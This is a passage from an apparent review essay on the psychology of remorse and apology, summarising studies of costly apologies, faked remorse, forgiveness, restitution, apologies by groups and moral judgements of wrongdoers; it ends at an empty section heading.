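When nearly everyone shows remorse, seeing it should raise your estimate by about one percentage point, but not seeing it should lower your estimate by 17. Defendants often gain little by showing remorse and lose more by not showing it, because they know that judges look for it, and judges know that they know. Judges who complain that courtroom apologies are worthless could therefore be consistent in thinking worse of a defendant who does not apologize.

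The example assumes that you know how often reformed and unreformed people show remorse, but real observers have to guess, and they can guess badly. The example also covers only the inference about reform. If you wanted the colleague to hold themselves accountable, as Dill and Darwall propose, a display of remorse might matter to you even if it barely changed your estimate of whether they had reformed.

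### Apologies that cost something

A wrongdoer who has really changed can stand out by doing something that the others would not bother to do. Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, turned this idea into a model based on costly signalling theory, which biologists developed to explain how animal signals can stay honest. Let *e* be what someone gains by exploiting you once, *c* what they gain from each round of cooperating with you, and *w* the probability that there will be another round. On average there will be *w*/(1 − *w*) further rounds. A costly apology separates sincere people from exploiters when its cost, *a*, satisfies

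*e* < *a* < *c* × *w*/(1 − *w*)

The model assumes that exploiters will not give up more than *e*, the gain from a single exploitation, to apologize. Sincere people will give up more if they expect to gain it back by cooperating with you. If *e* is 3, *c* is 1 and *w* is 0.9, you can expect nine more rounds on average, worth 9 in total, so an apology that requires giving up between 3 and 9 will distinguish sincere people from exploiters. If *w* is only 0.7, future cooperation is worth about 2.3, less than *e*, and no apology can distinguish them. So a costly apology should be most useful to a colleague who expects to work with you for years.

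In the Bayesian example, fewer unreformed people make the gesture if it has a cost. Suppose 40 per cent of reformed colleagues would offer to give up a bonus, but only 5 per cent of unreformed colleagues would. If the colleague makes the offer, the chance that they have reformed rises from 50 to 89 per cent. If they don't, it falls only to 39 per cent, because most reformed colleagues wouldn't offer either.

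Ohtsubo and Watanabe ran three experiments with Japanese students to test whether an apology seems more sincere when it costs the person apologising something. In one, 60 students imagined that a friend had kept their electronic dictionary for a week while they needed it for homework. They thought the apology was more sincere if the friend also bought them lunch (d = 0.88). But the lunch could have put them in a better mood, so the other experiments used costs that did not benefit the victim. The friend rebooked a flight to apologise sooner in one story and cancelled a shift at work in another. The effect was at least as large (d = 1.04).

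In the remaining experiment, 42 students were told that a partner, who was fictitious, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and given them 200. They all then received the same handwritten message: "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half believed that the partner had paid 500 yen to send it, and half believed that sending it had been free. The paid apology seemed more sincere (d = 1.11), and one of the 21 students who received it sent a complaint back, compared with seven of the 21 who received the free one.

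In a small follow-up with 20 people, participants believed that their partner had been equally unfair to two people and had paid to apologise to one of them but not to the other. All participants therefore had the same evidence about the partner's character, but those who received the paid apology rated it as more sincere, at 4.56 on average compared with 3.45 for the other message. This suggests that people read the cost as a sign of how much the offender values them in particular, as the relationship explanation implies, rather than as a sign of good character.

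Apologies that require no sacrifice can also work. Ohtsubo and Watanabe discuss a model by the economist Benjamin Ho in which such apologies stay honest because people who apologise falsely suffer in some other way, such as by being punished. Ohtsubo and Watanabe doubt that this works after a wrong, because a victim who says "I'll punish you next time" has just shown a reluctance to punish. But they agree that a victim with a lot to gain from the relationship and little to lose could sensibly forgive someone who sacrificed nothing to apologise.

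Experiments with games have produced mixed results. Ohtsubo and Watanabe describe three. In one, free apologies did little to restore trust. In another, they helped a little and costly apologies helped more. In the third, by Ho, free apologies helped and the size of the cost made no significant difference. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) note that anonymous strangers who have broken someone's trust often regain it with only promises and apologies. But in a field experiment on Uber's apologies to its customers, Halperin, Ho and colleagues found that a coupon for a future trip worked better than words alone, and that apologising repeatedly could be worse than sending nothing. The coupon was worth money to customers, so the result does not show that they cared what the apology cost Uber.

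### Faked remorse

Crying takes little effort, so the value of tears as evidence of remorse depends on how hard they are to fake. Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues filmed people describing real wrongs they had committed, with either genuine or invented remorse, and coded nearly 300,000 frames of video. People who faked remorse showed a wider range of emotions and hesitated more when they spoke. After a negative expression, they tended to show another emotion, while genuinely remorseful people more often went to a neutral face. The participants were 31 Canadian undergraduates, according to PsyPost, and the researchers found these differences by coding the video frame by frame, which nobody can do during a conversation.

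*Exploring remorse behaviors*, a thesis that compared authentic, exaggerated and feigned remorse, also raises doubts about whether people could see such differences. Compared with their baseline stories, participants who exaggerated or feigned remorse expressed more empathy, promised more often not to do it again, smiled less and made fewer excuses, as a remorseful person would. The differences were small enough that judges might not notice them. The 56 judges surveyed for the thesis were more likely to say that they relied on things such as a criminal record, an admission of guilt or an apology to the victim than on general behavioural cues.

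Words may be somewhat more informative. In *Remorse in oral and handwritten false confessions*, Villar, Arciuli and Paterson collected true and false confessions from 85 people and found a higher proportion of remorseful words in the true ones, whether spoken or written. But that comparison was between people who had done what they confessed to and people who had not. Your colleague did take the analysis, and detecting whether they are sorry is a different task.

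### Believing remorse without forgiving

Even when people believe a display of remorse, they may not forgive. *Embodied remorse* (Hornsey, Wohl and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies, with 3,818 participants, on whether kneeling or crying makes public apologies more effective. The apologies were real, but the researchers altered photographs to add or remove the gestures. In the first study, 196 Americans and 229 Japanese read about Tokyo Electric Power Company executives apologising for the Fukushima nuclear disaster (Young, 2019, *Crying or kneeling can help you make a public apology*). Some saw the executives kneeling, and others saw them standing with neutral faces. Later studies used apologies from a tearful South Korean president after the *Sewol* ferry disaster, in which 304 people died, and from individuals such as a swimmer who had posted a homophobic tweet and a scientist who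 had committed fraud.

Across six studies by Hornsey and colleagues, kneeling and crying made apologisers seem more remorseful, with small to medium effects. Partly because of this, participants also liked the apologiser more, felt more empathy and thought another offence less likely. Generally distrustful people responded at least as strongly as others. The gestures had no significant effect on forgiveness in any single study, and the effect in the pooled results was significant but negligible in size.

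This does not fit Gold and Weiner's explanation well, because participants thought the tearful wrongdoers less likely to reoffend, which should have made them more forgiving. The relationship explanation fits better. Most people will never deal with the head of a Japanese power company, so how much the company values them makes no difference to them. Hornsey told PsyPost that participants may simply have taken the common-sense view that one emotional display is not enough to win back the public's trust. Most participants were also not victims of the wrongs they read about, and may have felt that forgiving was not up to them.

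A simpler possibility is that effects shrink from one judgement to the next. Suppose that crying raises perceived remorse by a d of 0.3, that perceived remorse has a correlation of 0.3 with forgiveness, and that crying affects forgiveness in no other way. The effect on forgiveness would then be about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A study of 600 people would usually miss an effect that small, though six such studies together would probably detect it. Hornsey and colleagues reported this pattern, so their result does not mean that perceived remorse is irrelevant to forgiveness.

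A milder version of the same gap appears when friends put effort into an apology. Ohtsubo and Higuchi (2022) asked 790 Japanese workers to imagine, for example, that their boss had shouted at them because of a friend's text messages. The friend either travelled for more than two hours that night to apologise or waited until they next met. The table gives the correlation between the effort put into the apology and each judgement.

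| Friend's intention | Perceived sincerity | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know they were causing trouble | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Unclear | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Knew and put themselves first | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The friend's effort increased forgiveness in every version, but it increased perceived sincerity much more. Ohtsubo and Higuchi mention a similar difference in an earlier seven-country study by Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues, *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?* Ohtsubo and Watanabe's account of forgiveness helps to explain the difference. On their account, whether you forgive depends on how sincere you think the wrongdoer is, what you stand to gain from the relationship, and what you could lose if you are wrong, so an apology can convince you of the wrongdoer's sincerity without changing the other two.

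### Misreading people who are remorseful

People in different countries can interpret the same gesture differently. Young reports that the kneeling executives made a better impression on Americans than on Japanese participants, and that the Korean president's tears improved her standing with Americans but had no effect on Koreans. Nobody knows why, but Japanese people may expect a disgraced executive to kneel. Kneeling would then be weak evidence of reform, like the remorse shown by 95 per cent of reformed colleagues and 90 per cent of the others. An American who has never seen an executive kneel would take it as much stronger evidence.

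A 2002 meta-analysis by Elfenbein and Ambady found that people recognise emotions somewhat more accurately in members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. The studies mostly tested simple emotions such as fear and sadness, but a juror who is worse at recognising sadness in a defendant of another race could easily miss remorse as well.

Observers may also decide in advance whose remorse to believe. Greberman and Berryessa (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Remorse and Emotions in Research on Criminal-Legal Decision-Makers*, draw on interviews with 151 probation officers, who assess defendants before sentencing. When judging whether remorse was genuine, officers relied on characteristics they linked to violence, such as being male, belonging to a gang, having a long criminal record or coming from a particular culture. Some female officers found it hard to read male defendants'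 emotions, and some officers said they could not put themselves in the place of gang members. Past violence is not evidence that a person's remorse is false, but we cannot tell from the interviews how often the officers were wrong, because nobody knew which defendants were really sorry.

Illness can keep people from showing what they feel. Some of the officers worried that defendants with psychiatric diagnoses might feel remorse but be unable to express it in the usual way. Others became more suspicious of such defendants, whom they saw as unpredictable. Antipsychotic drugs can also hide remorse by flattening a person's expression. In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the United States Supreme Court reversed the murder conviction of David Riggins, who had to take an antipsychotic throughout his trial after the judge refused his request to stop. Justice Anthony Kennedy warned in a separate opinion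 that such drugs could prevent a defendant from showing remorse or compassion, which could be especially damaging at sentencing.

A person may also have good reasons to show no remorse. Innocent defendants have no wrong to feel remorse for, and Heath considers how their demeanour might contribute to wrongful convictions. Guilty defendants may be following legal advice. Greberman and Berryessa point out that an expression of remorse can count as an admission and lose the defendant an appeal.

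The Bayesian example shows how large such a mistake can be. Suppose your colleague takes a drug that dulls expression, and that 30 per cent of reformed people on this drug look remorseful, compared with 15 per cent of the others on it. If your colleague shows no remorse, the chance that they have reformed is still 45 per cent. If you don't know about the drug and use the usual figures of 80 and 40 per cent, you will estimate that chance at 25 per cent.

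## When victims forgive

Across the studies that Fehr and colleagues pooled, apology correlated with forgiveness at 0.42, as mentioned earlier, although you can believe that your colleague is sorry about the stolen analysis and still resent them. Of the other correlates they highlight, only two were stronger: how much empathy the victim felt for the offender (0.51) and how intentional the victim thought the harm was (−0.49). Anger was almost as strongly correlated as apology (−0.41), while the victim's age (0.06) and gender (0.01) had almost no correlation with forgiveness.

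The 0.42 figure is for apology, which is only a stand-in for remorse. The correlation does not separate the remorse in an apology from any admission of responsibility or offer of repair.

The correlation also doesn't measure how much an apology changes a victim's mind. Fehr and colleagues combined studies that used invented scenarios with studies in which people recalled real offences. In the recalled offences, the offenders who apologised may again be the ones whom victims would have forgiven anyway.

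With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.42 corresponds roughly to a d of 0.93, a large effect. If apologies caused the whole correlation, experiments that assign them at random should find differences of about that size, but most of the differences below are smaller.

### Empathy as the link

*Interpersonal forgiving in close relationships* (McCullough, Worthington and Rachal, 1997) traced part of the link between apology and forgiveness to empathy. According to *Do actions speak louder than words?* (Carlisle, Tsang and colleagues, 2012), the 1997 study suggests three ways in which empathy could lead to forgiveness. The victim might care that the offender is suffering from guilt, care that the offender feels lonely and cut off, or want to repair the relationship. But the students in the 1997 study were recalling past offences, so it did not establish whether empathy or forgiveness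 came first.

Chan and Feldman (2024), in *The link between Empathy and Forgiveness*, repeated the first of the 1997 studies and added an experiment. Reviewers approved their plan in advance, and 794 Americans took part. The original pattern held up well, with empathy correlating at 0.64 with forgiveness and at 0.45 with how much the offender seemed to have apologised. In the experiment, they tried to raise empathy in one group and lower it in another. The high-empathy group forgave more than either the low-empathy group or a control group (d of about 0.6). The low-empathy and control groups did not differ reliably, so the attempt to lower empathy may have failed.

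This is good evidence that empathy makes people more forgiving. But the high-empathy group in the same experiment also reported more of an apology (d of about 0.3), which is a reason to distrust the correlation between apology and forgiveness. Sympathetic victims may remember a fuller apology than they received, or thinking sympathetically may bring to mind offences that ended with an apology. In either case, the victim's empathy could produce some of the correlation even if the apology had no effect.

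### Victims who can take revenge

The claim about remorse would be more convincing if apologies also changed what victims do when they can retaliate. *The strength of a remorseful heart* (Beyens, Yu and colleagues, 2015) tested this with electric shocks. The researchers told 36 students in Beijing that they were competing against two other people to press a key as fast as possible, but a program controlled both opponents. Whenever a student lost a round in the first half, they received a shock at a strength the opponent had chosen. Three times out of four, this was the stronger shock, which the student had earlier rated 8 out of 10 for intensity.

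During a break, each student received a note from both opponents. One opponent apologised twice for the harm and promised to choose differently in the next part. The other wrote that the game was exciting and that the shocks probably didn't hurt much. The students then took over choosing the shocks. They believed neither opponent had known about this change when writing, so the apology would not look like an attempt to avoid revenge.

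The students chose the stronger shock for the apologiser 43 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the other opponent. Over 32 rounds against each, the apologiser received about one fewer strong shock. In a second experiment, 26 students played 80 rounds against each opponent and chose the stronger shock 48 per cent of the time for the apologiser and 56 per cent for the other, a difference of about six shocks. Both differences were statistically significant, but the students still chose the stronger shock for the apologiser nearly as often as for the other opponent.

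Even these small effects may not be due to the apology. The other note was close to an insult, and no opponent sent a neutral one. The students may have punished the second opponent more for making light of their pain, but punished the apologiser no less than they would have punished someone who sent a neutral note. The apologiser had also promised to go easier on them, a promise someone could make without remorse.

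### Apologies and repayment

Carlisle and colleagues separated apology from repayment in a game with a real prize. Students believed that they and another student were sharing out raffle tickets for a 50-dollar gift card. In the first round the other student, who did not exist, took eight of the ten tickets. In the second round every participant received nine tickets. Some believed the other student had given them these tickets to make up for the first round, and the rest believed they had got them by chance. Half of all participants also received a handwritten note in which the other student apologised for getting carried away and added, "I feel really bad that I did that".

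In the last round, participants divided ten tickets themselves. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much their choice was meant to express forgiveness.

| What the other student did | Tickets given to them | Wish to express forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither apologised nor repaid | 4.07 | 2.37 |
| Apologised | 4.30 | 4.37 |
| Repaid | 5.36 | 2.57 |
| Apologised and repaid | 5.96 | 4.43 |

Repayment led participants to give more tickets but made no difference to how much forgiveness they said they were expressing. The apology greatly increased the forgiveness they said they were expressing, but its effect on the number of tickets was not statistically significant.

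The apology may have affected what participants did as well as what they said. Participants who received an apology gave about 0.4 of a ticket more on average, and with only 109 people in these four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The extra tickets after repayment may not reflect forgiveness either, since people often return favours. Carlisle and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because participants whom the other student had repaid gave slightly more than participants whom nobody had wronged (an average of 5.00). But the repaid participants had just received nine tickets from the other student, so they had a favour to return, unlike the comparison group.

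A study of a more serious wrong gave clearer results. In *Apology and Restitution*, Witvliet, Root Luna and colleagues (2020) asked 61 students to imagine coming home to find that a burglar had taken their cash, credit cards, watch and a treasured keepsake. The police caught nobody. Each student then imagined four endings, in different orders. In one, the burglar sent an anonymous note saying that breaking in was wrong, that "my conscience is really eating at me", that they wished they had asked for help instead, and that they would never do it again. In another, a package arrived with the wallet, the watch and 60 dollars for the trouble. In the third, the student received both the full apology and the package, and in the fourth, the student spent a day replacing everything.

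| Ending | Forgiveness (6 to 30) | Empathy (8 to 48) | Unforgiveness (12 to 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.7 | 12.7 | 40.0 |
| Apology | 14.0 | 20.2 | 33.1 |
| Restitution | 16.7 | 23.8 | 28.1 |
| Both | 19.7 | 30.5 | 24.5 |

The burglar's apology raised forgiveness by about 3 points and returning the belongings raised it by about 6, each with or without the other. Even when the burglar did both, average forgiveness was only a little above the middle of the scale. The apology also raised empathy, as the 1997 account implies it should.

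This note expresses nearly everything that Maslen includes in remorse, so the study comes closer than the others to testing remorse itself. But Witvliet and colleagues did not include a burglar who admitted everything without distress, so the distress may have had no effect beyond that of the admission. The students also saw all four endings and could probably guess what the researchers expected.

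The relationship explanation from the previous section does not easily account for this result. The burglar is anonymous and the victim has no reason to expect to meet them again, yet the apology still raised forgiveness. Perhaps apologies affect people's feelings in the same way whether or not there is a relationship to save. The explanations based on character and accountability fit the result better, because both imply that remorse should matter even between strangers.

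Other studies suggest that victims want more than words. Carlisle and colleagues describe a game by Bottom and colleagues in which a computer-controlled partner betrayed participants and then apologised. Participants were more willing to cooperate again if the partner also offered to lose points to them for several rounds. Drell and Jaswal found that six- and seven-year-olds felt better when someone who had knocked over their tower of blocks offered to make up for it, but an apology alone was not enough.

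In *Walk the Talk*, Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues found much the same in people who read about harm to others. In one of their cases, a famous musician underpays the only technician of colour on her team. She then apologises, makes reparation by correcting the pay and adding a bonus, does both, or does neither and carries on planning her tour. In the first of three studies, readers rated the quality of each response from 0 to 6, partly by how likely they were to forgive. The average was 0.9 with neither an apology nor reparation, 2.2 with an apology, 2.7 with reparation and 3.1 with both, so the apology added 1.3 points on its own but only 0.4 on top of reparation.

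In the third study, readers judged an apology more sincere, remorseful and morally good than reparation, but they thought reparation was more likely to make a difference. A good apology may therefore be enough if you mainly want to know whether your colleague is sorry, but it won't put your name back on the analysis.

### When apologies fail or backfire

Apologies seem to do less for victims who think the harm was intended. Carlisle and colleagues cite experiments that Struthers and colleagues published in 2008, in which intent affected both how well apologies produced forgiveness and how willing people were to benefit the offender afterwards. They suggest that someone who hurts you on purpose may not value you much, and an apology has to overcome that evidence. Still, in the experiment by Forster and colleagues, an apology that came with a dollar helped even though the insults were deliberate.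 Ohbuchi and colleagues found that apologies also worked better for mild harm than for severe harm.

An apology can also make victims less forgiving. Zechmeister and colleagues gave people a test that was impossible to pass, supposedly by mistake, and a senior researcher then criticised their low scores. Depending on the condition, the experimenter responsible apologised, explained the mistake to the senior researcher so that the criticism was withdrawn, did both or did neither. Participants who received only an apology were less forgiving, and less willing to help the experimenter later, than those who received neither. Carlisle and colleagues suggest that an apology without any attempt to make amends can seem empty.

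But Ohbuchi and colleagues had earlier found that an apology improved people's opinion of an experimenter who had made mistakes, whereas undoing the harm without apologising did not. So a failure to make amends does not always make an apology backfire. Victims do seem to notice, though, when an apologiser could easily put things right and doesn't. Skarlicki and colleagues reported a similar reaction in a game about dividing money, in which apologising for an unfair offer could increase retaliation.

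In that game the apology came with the unfair offer. People also often apologise while rejecting someone, as when they turn down a date. Freedman, Burgoon and colleagues (2017), in *When Saying Sorry May Not Help*, asked 1,096 people to write a good way of saying no in one of four situations, such as telling a workmate that they could not join a weekly lunch. About 39 per cent of the replies included an apology. Other people imagined receiving the replies and found the ones with an apology more hurtful (d = 0.35). However, the writers chose whether to apologise, and people may apologise more when their answer is harsher.

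Freedman and colleagues varied whether a face-to-face rejection included an apology. Across their experiments, with 355 participants, people behaved more aggressively after a rejection with an apology than after one without. They did not say they felt more hurt, but people in earlier research had also been reluctant to say that a rejection had hurt them.

Turning someone down is often not wrong, so these results do not show that remorse after wrongdoing backfires. They do fit the cases of repetition and incomplete action discussed earlier. Someone who says "sorry" while excluding you from lunch does not intend to change the decision, and you are still excluded even if they feel distressed about it.

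### Apologies between groups

Remorse is also hard to show when a government or an armed group apologises, because nobody can observe a whole group feeling sorry. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Intergroup Apologies*, Nunney and Manstead (2021) describe mixed evidence on whether these apologies increase forgiveness. Leonard and colleagues found that an apology from one group to another did, but a 2015 review by Hornsey and colleagues concluded that such apologies generally do not, even when they have other benefits. In a 2008 experiment by Philpot and Hornsey, more remorse led to more forgiveness when an individual apologised but not when a group did. In 2019, Čehajić-Clancy and Brown found that people were more forgiving of a group that had committed atrocities when one of its members acknowledged the atrocities without emotion than when the member expressed guilt or shame.

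Nunney and Manstead used a real apology that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) made in 2002 for killing civilians during the conflict in Northern Ireland. Their participants lived in mainland Britain and were old enough to remember the conflict. In the first study, 260 people read versions of the apology attributed to the IRA, a smaller armed group or a single fighter. About 83 per cent thought the fighter should be forgiven, compared with about 43 per cent for either group. The fighter seemed more sincere, remorseful and trustworthy, and these impressions statistically accounted for the gap. Because everyone read an apology, the study cannot show how much forgiveness the apologies produced.

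The next two studies varied the emotion within an apology. In the second study, 180 people read an apology in either ordinary or stronger wording, such as "deeply sorry" instead of "sorry". Overall, the stronger wording made no reliable difference to forgiveness. It helped when the apology was otherwise plain, raising the average from 2.80 to 3.06 on a five-point scale. When the apology ended with commitments to compensation, equality and better relations, the average was 3.04 with the stronger wording and 3.23 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

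In the third study, with 228 people, Nunney and Manstead expressed the emotion in a single sentence near the start, which said that the group felt immense guilt, or shame, about having been able to commit such acts.

| Emotion in the apology | Average forgiveness (1 to 5) | Would forgive the IRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09 | 39% |
| Guilt | 3.52 | 59% |
| Shame | 3.57 | 64% |

Expressions of guilt and shame each raised forgiveness by between 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect for a single sentence. Nunney and Manstead emphasise shame, but it produced barely more forgiveness than guilt. Shame had a clearer advantage in how people viewed the group. They thought better of it when it expressed shame than when it expressed no emotion, whereas guilt made no reliable difference. This result counts against the idea that shame merely makes wrongdoers hide, since a group that publicly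 says it is ashamed is not hiding. Observers may take the admission as a sign of how seriously the group regards what it did.

It is unclear why one sentence worked so well when stronger wording throughout the text had not. Nunney and Manstead suspect that scattered expressions of remorse interfered with the practical commitments. The single sentence also drew attention to the group's responsibility for its acts, so it may have worked partly by acknowledging that responsibility. These results are too uneven to say with confidence that remorse helps groups win forgiveness.

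Public apologies may also be losing their effect as they become more common. Szanton and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Okimoto and colleagues in which people reminded of the recent surge in public apologies were more likely to expect one and less likely to find it satisfying. This result is consistent with the earlier calculation about common displays of remorse.

### Victims compared with onlookers

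Most of the people who judged the IRA's apology were not direct victims, and neither were the readers in the studies of prejudice. The people directly affected by the Northern Irish conflict did not respond differently from the others, but there may have been too few of them to detect a difference.

Experiments suggest that onlookers care more than victims about whether an apology is sincere. In 2007, Risen and Gilovich staged an offence and followed it with either a sincere or an insincere apology. Victims were forgiving towards both apologisers, while onlookers were kinder to the sincere one. In a 2008 study, Green, Burnette and Davis asked people to recall offences they had suffered or witnessed, and found that whether the offender had apologised made less difference to victims' forgiveness than to onlookers'.

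Although victims may have the most to lose from a false apology, they may also want to keep the friendship, end an uncomfortable conversation or avoid looking petty, and even a grudging apology lets them do so. An onlooker gains none of this by accepting a bad apology and can be stricter. If these motives matter, experiments with onlookers may exaggerate how much sincere remorse matters to actual victims and underestimate how readily victims forgive, or at least say they forgive, someone whose remorse is doubtful.

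### Feeling forgiving and saying so

Many people learn as children to answer "I'm sorry" with "that's all right". In their last study, Freedman and colleagues asked 426 people separately about feeling forgiveness and feeling obliged to express it. When a rejection included an apology, people felt more obliged to express forgiveness but did not feel more forgiving. A researcher who asked only whether people would say they forgave the person might have concluded that the apology made them more forgiving.

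The same pressure could affect experiments. In one that Beyens and colleagues describe, people decided whether to forgive another player whose choice had cost them money, and they forgave more often after an apology. But the researchers asked about forgiveness in every round, so participants may have answered out of politeness. Beyens and colleagues used shocks partly to avoid this problem.

There is no simple pattern in how apologies affected what victims did compared with what they said. The table gives the effect of an apology as d, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. A positive d means victims treated the apologiser better or expressed more forgiveness.

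| Experiment | What victims did | What victims said |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks, first experiment | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Shocks, second experiment | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Raffle tickets | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Burglary, belongings not returned | Not measured | 0.71 |
| Burglary, belongings returned | Not measured | 0.52 |

In the raffle experiment, the apology affected what participants said much more than what they did, which fits the idea that victims feel obliged to sound forgiving. In the shock experiments, it affected actions more, and neither difference in stated forgiveness was statistically significant. One reason may be that students in the shock experiments expressed a lot of forgiveness towards both opponents, between 5.5 and 5.9 out of 7, which left little room for the apology to raise it. The raffle question was also unusual, because it asked whether participants had divided the tickets to express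 forgiveness. Someone who has received no apology may find that an odd reason to give, even if they feel little resentment.

Measures that people cannot easily control might help, but they have been hard to interpret. Beyens and colleagues timed how quickly students could pair each opponent's belongings with pleasant and unpleasant words. Women were faster when the apologiser's belongings went with the pleasant words, which suggests a warmer automatic attitude towards that person, but men showed no reliable difference. The size of the effect did not reliably predict how students gave out shocks. In the burglary study, students' heart rates were calmer when they imagined receiving the apology, whether or not they also imagined getting their belongings back. In the note, the burglar promised never to do anything like it again, so the students may have been relieved rather than forgiving.

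## Judging the act and judging the person

Most people who hear about the stolen analysis are not victims of the theft. They may have nothing to forgive, but they still judge both the theft and the thief. If they judge the theft by what the thief did and intended, they should find it equally wrong whether or not the thief is sorry afterwards. But they might think better of a thief who is sorry, because people use almost any clue to judge someone's character.

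### What each judgement depends on

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) measured how much judgements such as wrongness and blame depend on what a person believed, what they wanted and what happened. In one scenario, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. Its eight versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will burn it, and whether her partner gets burned or happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote similar sets for seven other settings. Each group of 160 people answered only one type of question, so nobody could adjust their rating of blame to match their rating of wrongness.

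The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each detail explained.

| Question | What Jenny believed | What she wanted | Whether harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

In a further experiment, the partner let go in time but then picked up a different piece of hot metal and got burned anyway. When Jenny had been trying to burn her partner, people blamed her less in this case than when nobody got hurt, while their ratings of wrongness fell only slightly. The second piece of metal had nothing to do with what Jenny meant to do, so judgements of blame can change because of events that reveal nothing about intention. Cushman did not vary remorse, but it might affect blame in a similar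 way without affecting wrongness.

### What emotions reveal about a person

*A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, by Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier, argues that people who seem to be judging an act are often trying to work out whether the person is good or bad. In one study the paper describes, participants thought it was more immoral for a man to attack his girlfriend than to attack her cat, but thought the man who attacked the cat was more coldhearted and sadistic. On this account, an act is evidence about character, and it is stronger evidence when genuine emotions accompany it.

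A wrongdoer who enjoys the act is close to the opposite of a remorseful one. Uhlmann and colleagues describe work by Gromet, Goodwin and Darley in which signs that a killer had enjoyed the killing made people think worse of the killer but not of the killing. Remorse could plausibly improve people's view of a killer without making the killing seem less wrong. The comparison is inexact because the pleasure occurred during the act, while remorse usually comes afterwards.

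People can think better of someone for feeling guilty even when that person has done nothing wrong. *Is it good to feel bad about littering?* (Schwartz and Inbar, 2023) cites a study by Anderson and colleagues that included cases such as someone tripping and spilling coffee on a stranger. Participants rated the person's moral character more highly if the person said they felt guilty. Since participants already knew the spill was an accident, the guilt probably didn't raise their ratings by making the spill seem less deliberate.

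Stearns and Parrott (2012) examined which parts of guilt and shame make a good impression. In their first study, participants read a first-person account of a wrong, such as betraying someone's trust. They viewed the writer more favourably, and as more morally motivated, if the writer reported guilt or shame rather than no emotion.

The second study described the thoughts and wishes that go with each emotion. The guilty writer wanted to apologise. One ashamed writer felt worthless (private shame, in Stearns and Parrott's terms), and another worried about their reputation (public shame). A fourth writer expressed none of these. Some participants read about a lie and others about infidelity. Higher ratings in the table are more favourable.

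| What the writer expressed | Empathy for the victim: lie | Empathy for the victim: infidelity | How much participants liked the writer: lie | How much participants liked the writer: infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 5.62 | 5.17 | 5.89 | 5.14 |
| Private shame | 5.21 | 2.77 | 5.41 | 3.36 |
| Public shame | 4.03 | 2.29 | 4.82 | 3.67 |
| None of these | 2.65 | 2.83 | 3.67 | 3.44 |

Writers who expressed guilt made a good impression in both stories. Shame of either kind helped the liar, but it did not reliably make the unfaithful writer seem more likeable or empathetic. Perhaps someone who has cheated on a partner and writes about feeling worthless seems to be thinking mainly about themselves, like the colleague in the earlier example who tearfully calls themselves a fraud.

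As in Choi's second experiment, the guilty writer expressed a wish to apologise as well as bad feelings, so distress alone may not explain the better ratings. Participants rated the writer and their own feelings towards the writer, so the ratings don't show whether the lie or the infidelity itself seemed less wrong.

Shame can make as good an impression as remorse. In *Effects of remorse and shame and criminal justice experience on judgements*, Proeve and Howells (2006) asked justice studies students about a man who had committed a sexual offence. The students generally judged him more harshly if he showed no emotion, but whether he expressed remorse or shame made no difference.

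*Penitence congruity effect* (2022) is relevant to the earlier question of whether distress adds anything to a plain acknowledgement of the wrong. It reports five experiments on wrongdoers such as murderers, involving 1,558 people. The researchers varied whether the wrongdoer felt guilty and whether the wrongdoer believed that such an act is always wrong. Guilt and the belief each made the wrongdoer seem less immoral, by similar amounts. This suggests that distress does add something, although believing that murder is always wrong is not quite the same as admitting that one's own act was wrong.

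When participants compared several wrongdoers, guilt and the belief that the act was wrong each had a stronger effect if the wrongdoer had both. A murderer who felt guilty but thought murder could be justified was less believable. The extra benefit of having both disappeared when participants judged each wrongdoer separately, which is closer to how people usually hear about a wrong.

### Three ways to show remorse for an assault

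Silver and Berryessa (2021), in *Remorse, perceived offender immorality, and lay sentencing preferences*, asked about both the offender and the offence. In their online experiment, 352 people read about Jim, a 35-year-old man convicted of assault. A man called Ron bumps into Jim in the street. Jim knocks him down and keeps hitting and kicking him in anger, and Ron ends up in hospital. The last page of the story had four versions:

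- Jim appeared emotionally upset in court about hurting Ron.
- Jim said in court that he was sorry.
- Jim mentioned in court that he was paying Ron's medical bills.
- Jim showed no remorse.

Participants' ratings of how immoral Jim was varied with the remorse he showed. Those ratings were also correlated with how severe a sentence they wanted and how strongly they supported certain aims of sentencing, such as keeping Jim away from the public, rehabilitating him and repairing the harm. Silver and Berryessa therefore argue that remorse may affect sentencing preferences indirectly, by changing how people see the offender. But someone who already wanted a severe sentence might have rated Jim as immoral to justify it.

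The researchers also asked how wrong, harmful and intentional the assault was. Their abstract links remorse only to how immoral Jim seemed and does not mention the ratings of the assault. That omission doesn't show that remorse left those ratings unchanged. With about 88 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

Silver and Berryessa repeated parts of the analysis with students at two universities. The 131 students at the first read the same story. In the story given to the 103 at the second, Ron had Down's syndrome, and some of the questions were different. If the researchers divided the students evenly, only about 33 and 26 read each version, enough to detect large effects reliably but not small ones. The second university's measure of the assault's wrongfulness also combined ratings of how "morally blameworthy",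 wrong and cruel it was, so it could not separate wrongness from blame.

The experiment also had no version that left out Jim's reaction. Participants in the comparison group read that he showed no remorse, which may have made him seem cold. The experiment therefore can't separate credit for remorse from a penalty for showing none. The earlier calculation of how much a display should change your mind suggests that the penalty could be larger than the credit if people expect nearly every defendant to look sorry.

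### When a guilty conscience makes an act look worse

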